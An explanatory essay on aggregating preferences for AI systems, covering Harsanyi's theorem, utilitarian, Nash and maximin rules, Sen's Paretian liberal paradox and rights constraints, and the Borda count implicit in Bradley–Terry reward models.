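Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, reached the weighted sum from choices under risk. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does so too, and that society respects the Pareto principle. Society's utility must then be

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

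apart from a constant, with weights that stay the same for every alternative.

If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent too. The social value of a lottery therefore depends only on people's expected utilities. Society also uses expected utility, so the value it assigns to a coin flip between two outcomes is the average of their values. A function that always preserves averages in this way is linear, so social value is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities.

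Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that AI researchers often cite this theorem to justify aggregating preferences. They also describe Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights, which holds that someone who chose a policy without knowing which person they would be, with an equal chance of being anyone, would maximise average utility. In the clinic, that person expects a utility of 8.67 from x, 5.67 from y and 4.33 from z.

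Sen objected that the numbers in the theorem represent preferences between lotteries and need not measure welfare. John Weymark developed the objection in 1991, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Sen's and Weymark's work among the main contributions to the debate about what the theorem means for ethics.

Suppose the clinic's table measures welfare correctly, but the patients dislike risk. Each is indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and a coin flip between 2 and 8, although the coin flip gives 5 on average. The natural logarithm of welfare represents these preferences. Harsanyi's planner would then add up the logarithms and choose y instead of x, as in the earlier test of the sum. The planner would satisfy every condition of the theorem but would not maximise total welfare.

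A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the risks people accept are the best evidence of how much one outcome matters to them compared with another. But a patient may turn down a gamble because uncertainty frightens her, so her refusal is weak evidence of how much she would benefit from winning. Sen's objection blocks the step from "a weighted sum of these utilities" to utilitarianism, though the theorem's mathematics still holds.

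The theorem doesn't supply the weights either, because preferences between lotteries don't fix the scale of each person's utility. Harsanyi held that the weights have an objective basis only if there is enough factual information about the individuals. A further dispute concerns fairness. If two equally needy patients want the only home visit available, many people think the clinic should toss a coin. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that Harsanyi's planner sees no advantage in a coin toss, because the expected total is the same as when the clinic picks one of the patients.

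The choice of rule also depends on the kind of preference being combined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, adding up their answers may fairly measure their enjoyment, but it doesn't settle whether the model should copy the stories.

### What each rule overlooks

Critics of the utilitarian sum usually object first to how it handles distribution. The standard reply is Pigou's argument for moving money from rich to poor, but that argument is weak when people differ in what they can do with a resource. In a simulation by Hall and colleagues, a server divides transmission power between three video streams. The sum gives all the power to the streams with the most efficient connections. The Nash product gives each stream equal power, and maximin moves all three toward the same frame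 rate, even when that is inefficient.

Maximin has the opposite fault. It would reject a change that gives 10,000 patients 5 points each if the worst-off patient loses a tenth of a point. This objection assumes that the sizes of gains and losses can be compared, which someone who can compare only levels may consistently deny. But few clinics know so little, and one that can tell the gain is large could use a compromise rule instead. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that comparing levels takes less information in practice than comparing gains. The better defence of maximin is the ethical view that the worst-off person has the strongest claim, even when honouring it leaves others much worse off.

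The Nash product needs no comparison between people, but its benchmark can decide the result.

| Benchmark for groups 1, 2 and 3 | x | y | z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 112 | 72 | y |
| 0, 0, 1 | 80 | 56 | 60 | x |
| 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 35 | 26.25 | 47.25 | z |

Every policy is better for every group than any of the three benchmarks, so none of the benchmarks is obviously wrong. If the clinic uses its current service as the benchmark, a group it already serves well gains influence, because a policy that barely improves that group's service brings the product close to zero. A neglected group loses influence because its benchmark is low. A minimum standard of care for everyone would be an easier benchmark to defend.

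### Groups of unequal size

So far the clinic's groups have been equal in size. Suppose instead that group 1 has 1,000 patients, group 2 has 3,000 and group 3 has 2,000. If anonymity applies to patients, each group's weight in the sum should be its number of patients. The totals, in thousands, are then 33 for x, 35 for y and 27 for z, so y wins.

The Nash product uses group size as an exponent. With exponents of 1, 3 and 2, policy x scores 20 × 1³ × 5² = 500, y scores 14,336 and z scores 6,912. Maximin still picks z because it doesn't depend on the size of the worst-off group.

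Giving unequal groups equal weights can lead to disputes about where one group ends and another begins. Suppose the three groups are equal in size again, but somebody splits group 1 into patients who drive and patients who take the bus. With equal exponents, the Nash products become 2,000 for x, 784 for y and 216 for z, so x replaces y as the chosen option even though the patients are the same. Basing the exponents on the number of patients in each group prevents this.

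Weights can also express entitlements, such as the priority levels, access rights and ownership shares that Hall and colleagues mention. When investors split a profit by maximizing the Nash product with exponents proportional to their investments, each gets the same gain per pound invested. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the annotators most directly affected by a harm, partly because those annotators tend to know more about it.

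A single weight may therefore combine the number of people in a group, the exchange rate between their utilities and others', and any special claim they have. If groups 1 and 3 are equal in size and weight, and group 2 has twice as many members and a 20 per cent higher value per point, the ratio of group 2's weight to each of the others is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. This is above the 2.29 at which y overtakes x. A patient might accept the headcount but dispute the 20 per cent, so the clinic should publish the components separately.

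### Three ways to cut solar power

Hall and colleagues turn these results into a procedure for engineers. Designers first identify what each person gains or loses. They then decide which comparisons between people they can defend, which determines the type of rule. Next, they set the rule's weights, benchmark or inequality correction. Finally, they calculate the best option and publish it with their assumptions.

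Hall and colleagues' main example is a grid operator who has to cut the output of household solar panels. Suppose households A, B and C can each generate 6 kilowatts. C is at the far end of the line, where each kilowatt takes up twice as much grid capacity, so the grid can accept any outputs where A + B + 2C is at most 12. For the first step, they define a household's cost as θ times the kilowatts it loses, where θ measures how much each lost kilowatt matters to that household.

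| What the operator claims to know | Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lost kilowatt costs every household the same | Sum | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Costs differ in ways nobody can verify | Nash product | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Only which household suffers most | Maximin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

In the third step, the operator gives the households equal weights because none has a prior claim. It uses complete disconnection as the benchmark for the Nash product.

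The sum is very sensitive to the assumption that a lost kilowatt matters equally to every household. If each kilowatt mattered more than twice as much to C as to the others, an operator using the sum would accept all 6 of C's kilowatts and none from A or B. The Nash product would still give 4, 4 and 2, since multiplying one household's θ by a constant doesn't affect it. But the operator doesn't need to know θ exactly to use the sum. If it can show that C's θ is no more than 1.8 times the others', the sum gives the same answer throughout that range.

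The informational case for maximin is less convincing in this example. Hall and colleagues assume that all households have the same θ, which is how they know that equal cuts hurt them equally. An operator that knew this could also add up the losses, so it would have to prefer equal cuts because it thinks they are fairer, and the specification should say so. Following the four steps makes this judgment visible, but someone still has to make it.

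### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which they don't. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

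No fixed weights reproduce the bet. Suppose Alice's and Bob's weights add up to 1. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits it if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to Alice if her weight is above 2/3.

Critch and Russell prove that the robot must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. Otherwise, its policy could be changed in a way that both people would have accepted in advance. If the cake turns out to be red, which Alice thought nine times as likely as Bob did, equal starting weights become 9 to 1 in her favour, and she gets the whole cake. The theorem applies to people who know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

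The bet always produces a total utility of 30, less than the 40 from splitting the cake. Alice and Bob agree to it only because each expects 27, and at least one of them must be mistaken. In the clinic, a group that wrongly predicted a mild flu season would lose priority when the season turned out severe, even though its members needed care as much as before. Shifting weights suit companies or countries that knowingly accept such a bet to share a system. Critch's main motive is to make joint ownership of powerful AI more attractive than an arms race. For patients, it would be better to improve the forecast. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) also favours bringing people's probabilities together when the system is better informed than they are.

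People may need to agree only roughly on probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) describes an earlier theorem in which each person considers a range of probabilities, and the planner can respect everyone only if all the ranges overlap. If the clinic's groups put the chance of a funding cut at 25 to 35 per cent, 30 to 40 per cent, and 33 to 45 per cent, the planner can use a figure between 33 and 35 per cent.

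Nakamura shows that this escape is fragile. In his model, people also regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. Under the Pareto principle, the planner can give positive weight only to people who share a most plausible probability. If the three groups find 30, 31 and 32 per cent most plausible, respectively, the planner must ignore two of them, even if each group finds the others' figures nearly as plausible. The proof assumes that for each person there are two outcomes that only that person cares about. The result is a strong reason not to apply the Pareto principle to agreements that depend on conflicting forecasts.

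Even when people agree on the probabilities, maximin can choose an option before the outcome is known that it would reject under every possible outcome. Summing utilities avoids this. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, imagine two researchers, Jeremy and John, deciding whether to work in a laboratory or a café. Suppose the café gives Jeremy 0 and John 10 in sunshine, and the reverse in rain, while the laboratory always gives both 1. Maximin picks the laboratory if the weather is known. But if sunshine and rain are equally likely, the café gives each an expected utility of 5, so maximin applied to expected utilities picks the café. The sum picks the café in every case.

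Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos prove that, among rules that meet four conditions satisfied by both the sum and maximin, only the sum avoids such switches when everyone uses the same probabilities. If people instead judge each option by their own worst case, the café is worth 0 to both of them, and the sum switches. Only maximin avoids switches in that setting. When each person may hold different probabilities, no rule that meets the four conditions avoids them.

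### An aligned policy defined by a welfare rule

Berdoz and Wattenhofer, whose aligned agent maximises expected discounted social welfare, measure welfare at each moment by a *power mean*:

W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + uₙ^q) / n)^(1/q).

With q = 1, this is the average. As q approaches 0, it ranks policies as the Nash product does with a benchmark of zero, and as q falls towards minus infinity, it becomes maximin. In the clinic, x ranks first when q is above about 0.07, y when q is between about −0.86 and 0.07, and z when q is below about −0.86. An agent could therefore count as aligned while choosing any of the three policies, depending on the q its developer picked.

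The agent uses a *world model*, which predicts how each action would change society. It simulates possible futures, asks a sample of people to rate them, and plans ahead. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that for any finite q, an agent can come within ε of the best achievable welfare if, for every situation and action, the world model's error is below

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8D²).

Here γ is the discount factor and D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible welfare totals. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

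This condition is extremely demanding. With γ = 0.95 and a permitted shortfall of 10 per cent of D, the error must stay below about 8 billionths. For an event with a true probability of 50 per cent, the prediction would have to be within 0.006 of a percentage point. A less accurate model might still work, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that the condition is difficult to meet in practice and propose a more modest safeguard, which blocks any action that might lead to a state from which even the best policy would be unsatisfactory.

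They also assume that the society always has the same members, whose utilities never change. This leaves out births and deaths, and patients who learn to expect less after years of poor care. People must also be able to rate futures they have never experienced.

A less obvious assumption is that the agent measures welfare at each moment and then adds up the results. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two people must do a task twice. Each time, either one of them does it alone and loses 10 units of welfare, or they share it and lose 8 each. An agent that applies maximin at each moment makes them share both times, so each person loses 16. If they took turns, each would lose only 10. A clinic that wants its system to let groups take turns would have to add up each patient's utility over time before applying the rule.

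## Reserving some decisions for individuals

A clinic that follows any of these rules could weigh a patient's wish to refuse a nurse's home visit against her neighbours' opinions. Suppose Ana gets a utility of 6 from refusing a visit and 4 from accepting one. Her neighbour Ben, who disapproves of people refusing care, gets 2 if she refuses and 9 if she accepts. Sending the nurse scores higher than not sending her on the sum (13 to 8), the Nash product with a benchmark of zero (36 to 12) and maximin (4 to 2). Yet many people would say that Ben's disapproval shouldn't count at all, because the decision is about who enters Ana's home.

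Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, examined the claim that some personal decisions should be left to the individual. For example, society should let you have pink walls even if most people would prefer them white, and let you sleep on your belly even if many people think you should sleep on your back. Sen proved that even a very weak version of this demand conflicts with the Pareto principle.

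### Sen's theorem

In this setting, a person is *decisive* over two alternatives if, whichever she prefers, society never chooses the other when her preferred one is available. The theorem has three conditions. The first two, unrestricted domain and the Pareto principle, are modified versions of Arrow's. The rule now only has to make a choice rather than rank the alternatives, and it must never choose an alternative if everyone prefers another available one. The third, *minimal liberalism*, requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of alternatives.

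No rule meets all three conditions. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more for Prude to have to read it. If each may decide whether he himself reads the book, "nobody" beats "Prude" and "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so "Prude" beats "Lewd" by the Pareto principle. Every outcome loses to another, so none can be chosen under the rule.

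The same thing can happen when the two people's pairs have no alternative in common. Let person 1 decide between a and b, and person 2 between c and d. Suppose person 1 ranks the alternatives d, a, b, c and person 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. Then a beats b because of person 1, b beats c because both people prefer it, c beats d because of person 2, and d beats a because both people prefer it. If both people were decisive over the same pair, disagreeing about it would be enough to produce a contradiction.

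This proof does not use transitivity or independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Mishra points out. Sen's theorem therefore still applies to a developer who has given up one of those conditions to avoid Arrow's theorem.

### Why comparing utilities does not help

Comparing people's utilities gets around Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the Pareto principle and individual rights. Suppose the utilities for Prude and Lewd are 9 and 0 if nobody reads the book, 5 and 9 if Prude does, and 1 and 6 if Lewd does. The totals are 9, 14 and 7, so maximizing the sum would make Prude read the book against his will. If Prude's 9 were a 20, maximizing the sum would leave the book unread and stop Lewd from reading it. Lewd reading the book is the only outcome that respects both people's decisions about their own reading, but a rule that follows the Pareto principle can't choose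 it, because both people would rather Prude read the book than Lewd. As long as they rank the outcomes this way, more accurate utilities can change whose decision the rule overrides but can't stop it from overriding one.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen explains that neither side of the conflict depends on such comparisons. Ana has a claim to decide who enters her home because it is her home, whether or not she feels more strongly about it than Ben does. The Pareto principle applies when everyone prefers the same one of two options, however much each person cares.

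Sen was objecting more broadly to *welfarism*, the view that we should rank alternatives only by the utilities people get from them. The same four numbers could describe a clinic's choice between two layouts for its waiting room, where Ana gets 6 from the first and 4 from the second, and Ben gets 2 and 9. Both of them use the room, so it seems reasonable to add up their utilities and choose the second layout. A welfarist rule that does this must also send the nurse to Ana's home, because the utilities are the same. Anyone who accepts the sum for the waiting room but not for Ana's home is also considering whose business each decision is, which the utilities leave out.

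A welfarist could answer that the numbers for Ana's home leave out the effects on other patients. If the clinic overrode refusals, those patients would worry about who might turn up at their own doors, and some would stop asking for help. With these effects included, the total might favour leaving Ana alone. That is often true, and it gives even a utilitarian clinic a good reason to respect refusals. But Ana would be safe only as long as the total came out in her favour. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, treat privacy as a separate consideration for this reason. When legislators assess a law on internet security, the right to privacy matters as well as the law's effects on utility, whatever those effects are.

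### What counts as a personal decision

Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham objected that Sen had misdescribed liberalism, which in their view has no general presumption in favour of individual choice once a choice affects other people's welfare. In a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1971) called this version of liberalism an "empty box", because it would protect people's freedom only when nobody objected to what they did. Liberals are usually needed when a person wants to read, wear or say something that others, perhaps everybody else, think she should not.

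Some later conditions have a similar gap. Nakamura proves that a planner can let people decide certain matters for themselves and still follow unanimous preferences between outcomes that involve no uncertainty. But his condition covers a person's choice only when everyone else gets the same utility either way. Ben's utility depends on which option Ana chooses, so the condition doesn't protect her against him.

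Saari and Petron (2019) suggest a compromise that lets a person decide unless the choice imposes "strong negative externalities" on others. Like the principle that people may do as they like until they harm someone, this works only if somebody first separates harm from disapproval, and rankings don't contain that distinction. When Lewd reads the book instead of leaving it unread, Prude goes from his best outcome to his worst, which is about as strong an effect as a ranking can show. If strength of feeling is the test, people lose the right to decide for themselves whenever others disapprove strongly enough.

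The theorem doesn't depend on the book example, which has another flaw. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that Prude and Lewd don't have independent private domains, because there is only one copy of the book and at most one of them can read it. Pattanaik and Xu likewise call the case a classical allocation problem, in which a planner has to assign one indivisible object. Suppose instead that Prude and Lewd each own a copy and rank the four possible outcomes as follows.

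| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reads | 1st | 4th |
| Only Prude reads | 2nd | 2nd |
| Only Lewd reads | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both read | 4th | 1st |

Prude prefers not to read the book whether or not Lewd reads it, and Lewd prefers to read it whether or not Prude does. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that only Prude did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up with a result that both like less than another they could have had.

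### Rights as limits and as permitted moves

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick replied to Sen that rights don't belong in a social ranking. People exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and society may then rank the remaining options. Once Prude has left his book closed and Lewd has opened his, society has nothing left to rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick thought people have these rights before any state or social contract exists, so no institution has the authority to vote them away.

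Nozick's approach is close to how doctors treat consent, and it explains why the clinic shouldn't be calculating Ben's utility at all. But Prude and Lewd would still both prefer a different outcome. Nozick avoids the contradiction by not applying the Pareto principle to matters that rights have settled, so he gives up one of Sen's three conditions, as the theorem requires.

Other theorists, including Robert Sugden and Peter Gärdenfors, developed the idea using game theory. On this account, a right is a list of moves that a person may make and others may not block or punish, and everyone's moves together determine the outcome. Sugden (1985) argues in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty and that Sen's later defence of it fails.

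Pattanaik and Xu illustrate the difference with two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. Person 1 would like to match and person 2 would like to differ. With person 1's shirt named first, their rankings are:

- Person 1: white–white, blue–blue, white–blue, blue–white.
- Person 2: white–blue, blue–white, white–white, blue–blue.

Neither knows what the other wants, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad, and both wear white. Person 2 would have preferred white–blue. If we say he was decisive over those two outcomes, as Sen's definition allows, society violated his right even though nobody stopped him from putting on the blue shirt.

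The same rankings reveal a worse problem for rights over outcomes. Suppose each person is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in his own shirt. Person 2 wants to differ, so white–white loses to white–blue and blue–blue loses to blue–white. Person 1 wants to match, so white–blue loses to blue–blue and blue–white loses to white–white. Every outcome loses to another, so the rights conflict even without the Pareto principle, as Allan Gibbard found in 1974. Permission to choose one's own shirt causes no such conflict, since both people can always use it.

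Lists of permitted moves also have a weakness, because many rights depend on motives. An employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not for her religion. Pattanaik and Xu argue that a list containing only actions can't express this restriction, since the dismissal is the same action whatever the motive. Similarly, a clinic's scheduling system might be allowed to give a patient a late appointment, but not because she complained last month. An auditor would need to know why the system chose that slot to tell whether it broke the rule.

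The game account doesn't settle the disagreement with Sen either. The two-copy case is already a game in which both players make only permitted moves, yet both prefer another result to the one they reach. In his Nobel lecture, Sen concedes that his original formulation is incomplete because liberty includes being in charge of a choice, but he maintains that getting what one would have chosen also matters. Suppose Ana refuses the nurse by letter, and the clinic sends one anyway because nobody opens the post. She was free to refuse at every stage, but she didn't get what she chose.

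### Waiving and trading rights

Gibbard's own solution lets rights lapse when using them would backfire. In the case with one copy, if Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. So Prude waives his right and reads it. More exactly, a person's claim to a over b lapses if other people's rights or a unanimous preference would then lead from a to something that person likes no better than b. This removes the contradiction and satisfies the Pareto principle.

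But Prude never waives his right himself. The rule removes it when everybody's rankings imply that he would be better off without it. A clinic using this rule could tell Ana that her refusal no longer stands because its model of her neighbours implies that she would regret refusing. She might agree to withdraw her refusal if the clinic explained why, but the clinic should ask her first.

A real agreement between the two would avoid this objection. Holbo (2009), in the blog post *Lewd and Prude*, sees no conflict with liberalism if the two men agree that Prude will read and Lewd won't, because liberals let people make contracts, even very silly ones. But in the version with two copies, each would gain by breaking the deal. Once Prude has read his book, Lewd would like to read his too. A commenter on Holbo's post observes that if Lewd opened the book a week later, the state would have to penalise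 him. Another replies that the deal makes sense only as a private arrangement between friends. Such an arrangement would avoid the penalties but leave both men free to cheat.

Sen later argued that enforcing the deal could threaten liberty more than the original disagreement did, because someone would have to check that Prude was reading the book and Lewd wasn't. He also questioned whether the two would want such a deal. Lewd might be delighted if Prude read the book but still think it wrong to bargain over another person's reading.

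Prude and Lewd may trade to reach the outcome they both prefer, if they choose to. The possibility of such a trade doesn't justify a rule that imposes the outcome on the grounds that they would have agreed to it. An AI system that predicts preferences could easily treat a predicted agreement as a real one.

### Preferences about other people's lives

The contradiction between Prude and Lewd arises because each cares so much about what the other reads. Julian Blau showed in 1975 that it arises only when people have such preferences, which economists call *nosy*. One remedy is to ignore nosy preferences. That leaves only Prude's preference not to read the book and Lewd's preference to read it. "Lewd reads it" satisfies both, so the contradiction disappears.

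But people have good reasons for caring about each other's lives. Ana's daughter may want Ana to accept the nurse because she has seen her fall. If the clinic ignored every preference about other people, it would also ignore patients who rank home visits first because they think housebound people have the most urgent claim. Those judgments are useful when the clinic chooses a policy for everyone. It would be better to discount nosy preferences only where they concern somebody's personal decisions, but then the clinic needs a list of personal decisions before it can combine any preferences.

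Sen preferred to keep people's preferences as they are and limit the Pareto principle. In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), he distinguished between having a preference and wanting it to count. Lewd may still want Prude to read the book while accepting that it is none of his business. Sen's modified principle follows a unanimous preference only if everyone wants that preference to count. Since Lewd doesn't, the principle no longer ranks "Prude" above "Lewd". The two rights then give a consistent ranking, with "Lewd" first, "nobody" second and "Prude" last. Sen showed that there is no contradiction if at least one person wants to count only those of her preferences that are compatible with everyone's rights.

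This solution is attractive because it lets people have preferences about each other's private choices without giving them power over those choices. But it requires information that almost nobody collects. An annotator who marks one response as better doesn't record whether she wants that judgment to determine what strangers receive. A developer could ask, but some annotators would surely say yes every time.

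The solution also leaves Prude and Lewd's rights dependent on somebody's tolerance. A patient who can keep her front door shut only because her neighbours happen to be broad-minded is in a weak position. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that a version of Sen's paradox arises from the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, under which you are unfree if someone can interfere with you at will, even if they never do. The paper also questions whether a republican can easily escape the paradox by assuming that troublesome preferences won't occur.

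By the time of his Nobel lecture, Sen was proposing a looser approach, in which liberty and unanimous preference each limit the other and the priority between them takes account of the trade-offs that people themselves endorse. This is sensible, but it doesn't give a designer a procedure, and people may disagree about the priorities too.

### Two annotators and a political party

Mishra uses Sen's theorem to argue that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone. In his example, two annotators, A and B, rank three statements about a political party. Output 1 calls the party fascist, output 2 denies that it is, and output 3 calls its agenda complicated and says it fits neither description. A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values put output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and concludes that this conflicts with the Pareto principle.

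The demands in Mishra's example don't conflict. Both annotators prefer output 3 to output 1, which fits the first of these judgments. They disagree about the other two pairs, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply to those. The ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies every demand. It is B's own ranking, and Mishra lets B decide both disputed pairs. Sen's theorem requires two people who each have the right to decide a pair.

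The same preferences do produce a contradiction if we assign the rights differently. If A decides between outputs 1 and 2, and B decides between outputs 2 and 3, then 1 beats 2 because A prefers it, 2 beats 3 because B prefers it, and 3 beats 1 because both annotators prefer it. But it is hard to see why A should have the right to decide whether a chatbot calls a party fascist.

In Sen's examples, a person decides between two alternatives that differ only in something personal to her, like the colour of her walls. A statement that a chatbot will give to every user isn't personal to any one annotator. Minimal liberalism doesn't entitle an annotator to settle its wording, because he would be deciding what other people read.

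If each user gets her own answer, the alternatives are combinations, such as a blunt answer for A and a neutral one for B, and each user can reasonably claim to decide her own part. Sen's contradiction can then arise, but only if the users care about each other's answers as much as Prude and Lewd do. Mishra gives a better example of a personal matter, in which a student would rather not encounter language she considers racist. A chatbot answering her alone can avoid such language without changing what anyone else sees, but a chatbot on a shared classroom screen can't.

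Mishra's conclusion about RLHF therefore doesn't follow from Sen's theorem. A simpler obstacle to giving everyone the same response doesn't depend on the theorem. If one user wants a short answer and another wants a long one, no single answer suits both.

### Deciding what other users may see

Content moderation is harder because people often have preferences about what others see. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes such nosy preferences as ubiquitous here. Its examples include wanting to keep bomb-building instructions from others, prevent the disclosure of other people's data, and keep certain content from everyone. The chapter concludes from Sen's theorem that it may be impossible to respect both individual autonomy and collective efficiency.

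That conclusion is correct, but the category of nosy preferences is too broad to guide a moderator. Someone who objects to bomb instructions is partly worried about her own safety, which is not another person's private business. Someone who objects to a stranger reading erotic fiction is much more like Prude. *Aggregation* calls both preferences nosy, although the first concerns a possible harm to third parties and the second probably doesn't. Discounting all nosy preferences would mean ignoring potential bomb victims, while counting them all would let the most easily offended users decide what everyone else reads.

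The chapter also distinguishes nosiness from paternalism, because a nosy person cares about your choices for her own sake, not yours. The distinction isn't entirely consistent, since the chapter's own list of nosy preferences includes paternalism. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to synthesise a drug, the refusal may protect the user, other people, or both. Developers should say which, because the justifications have different limits. A warning may be enough to protect an adult from herself, but it doesn't protect the people she might sell the drug to.

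*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) finds that in both Germany and the United States, people who identify as liberal or left-wing support moderation by AI systems more than conservatives do. People with personal experience of AI also support it more. But someone who supports moderation may want to avoid seeing certain content themselves, or may want nobody to see it. A developer who wants to know how far users would restrict each other has to ask about these two preferences separately.

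### Constraints, settings and penalties

A developer can protect personal decisions in an AI system in at least three ways. The most direct is to put rights outside the objective as fixed constraints. The clinic's system would first remove every action that sends a nurse to someone who has refused one, then choose the best schedule from the remaining options, regardless of how much utility Ben, or a thousand people like him, would get from the visit.

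These constraints should forbid actions rather than outcomes, since the shirt example shows that rights over outcomes can exclude every option. Constraints on actions can still conflict. Suppose a clinic's chatbot must show patients everything in their own records and must never reveal another person's medical details. If a patient's record mentions her brother's illness, every response breaks one constraint, so the designers need to decide in advance which one takes priority. A rigid constraint can also do harm in cases nobody foresaw, such as when Ana refused the nurse yesterday and is now lying unconscious on the kitchen floor.

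Somebody must also write the list of reserved decisions, and a developer can't look up the rights that Nozick thought people have by nature. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers rights that all members of a community agree on in a constitution. These rights can lead to a paradox like Sen's, but if the community chose the right actions to protect, conflicts will be rare and the losses small. This is a reason to keep the list short and to let the people affected help write it.

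Personal settings suit matters that affect only the user, such as the tone of an answer, and a later section covers how developers train models to adapt to them. They don't work for requests that could harm others, such as writing malware, so developers have to set outer limits for everyone. Setting those limits is a collective choice that again involves people's views about each other's behaviour. Settings can also give control to the wrong person, for example if an employer chooses them for the staff.

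*Aggregation* recommends that when a system overrides what users want, it should tell them, interfere as little as possible, and let them insist on their original choice. This is good advice when only the user is at risk, but when a chatbot refuses to write malware because it could harm other people, it can't let the user override the refusal.

The third design keeps rights inside the objective and subtracts a penalty for each violation. This is convenient for engineers because the system still maximises a single number and always has an option it can choose. In Ana's case, sending the nurse raises total utility by 5, so a penalty of 10 protects her. But if a second neighbour feels as Ben does, Ana still loses 2 while each neighbour gains 7. The total gain is then 12, which exceeds the penalty, so the system sends the nurse. With a penalty of 100, the system sends the nurse once 15 neighbours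 feel this way. The penalty therefore stops protecting Ana when enough people disapprove of her, which is when she most needs protection.

The size of the penalty also has no meaning apart from the utility scale. Multiplying everyone's utilities by 10 preserves every comparison between people, but it makes a fixed penalty a tenth as effective.

A very large penalty would work almost like a constraint, except that a system minimising the number of violations would enter one home without consent if that prevented two other unwanted visits. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) describes Nozick's objection to this reasoning, using the example of violating an innocent person's rights to prevent a mob from violating many more. For Nozick, other people's rights limit what you may do to them, even when violating those rights would reduce the total number of violations. Many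 people would make an exception if the mob were large enough, and a penalty allows for that. A penalty also suits minor claims, such as a patient's wish to hear from the clinic by letter. Most patients would expect the system to ignore that wish if a phone call could get them urgent treatment.

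## What standard training does when annotators disagree

Even if a chatbot's developer never chooses an aggregation rule, the usual way of fitting a reward model applies one, which under simple conditions is the Borda count.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

The reward model gives each response a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic curve. Each time an annotator prefers a to b, training adds a penalty, or *loss*, of

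log(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

Suppose all the responses answer one prompt, annotators compare every pair equally often, and each response can have any score. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b. A small increase in r(a) then changes the loss in proportion to the sum, over all the other responses b, of

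σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b).

At the minimum this sum is zero for every response, so

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b).

The right-hand side is a's Borda count divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is the share of comparisons a should win according to the scores, summed over its opponents. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all responses b, including a. The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

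Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. If some responses appear in more comparisons than others, the result still holds, but each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears.

In the earlier example with five annotators, two rank the responses A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. The best-fitting scores are 0.31 for A, 0 for C and −1.24 for B. Under these scores, 58 per cent of annotators would prefer A to C, but 60 per cent actually prefer C to A.

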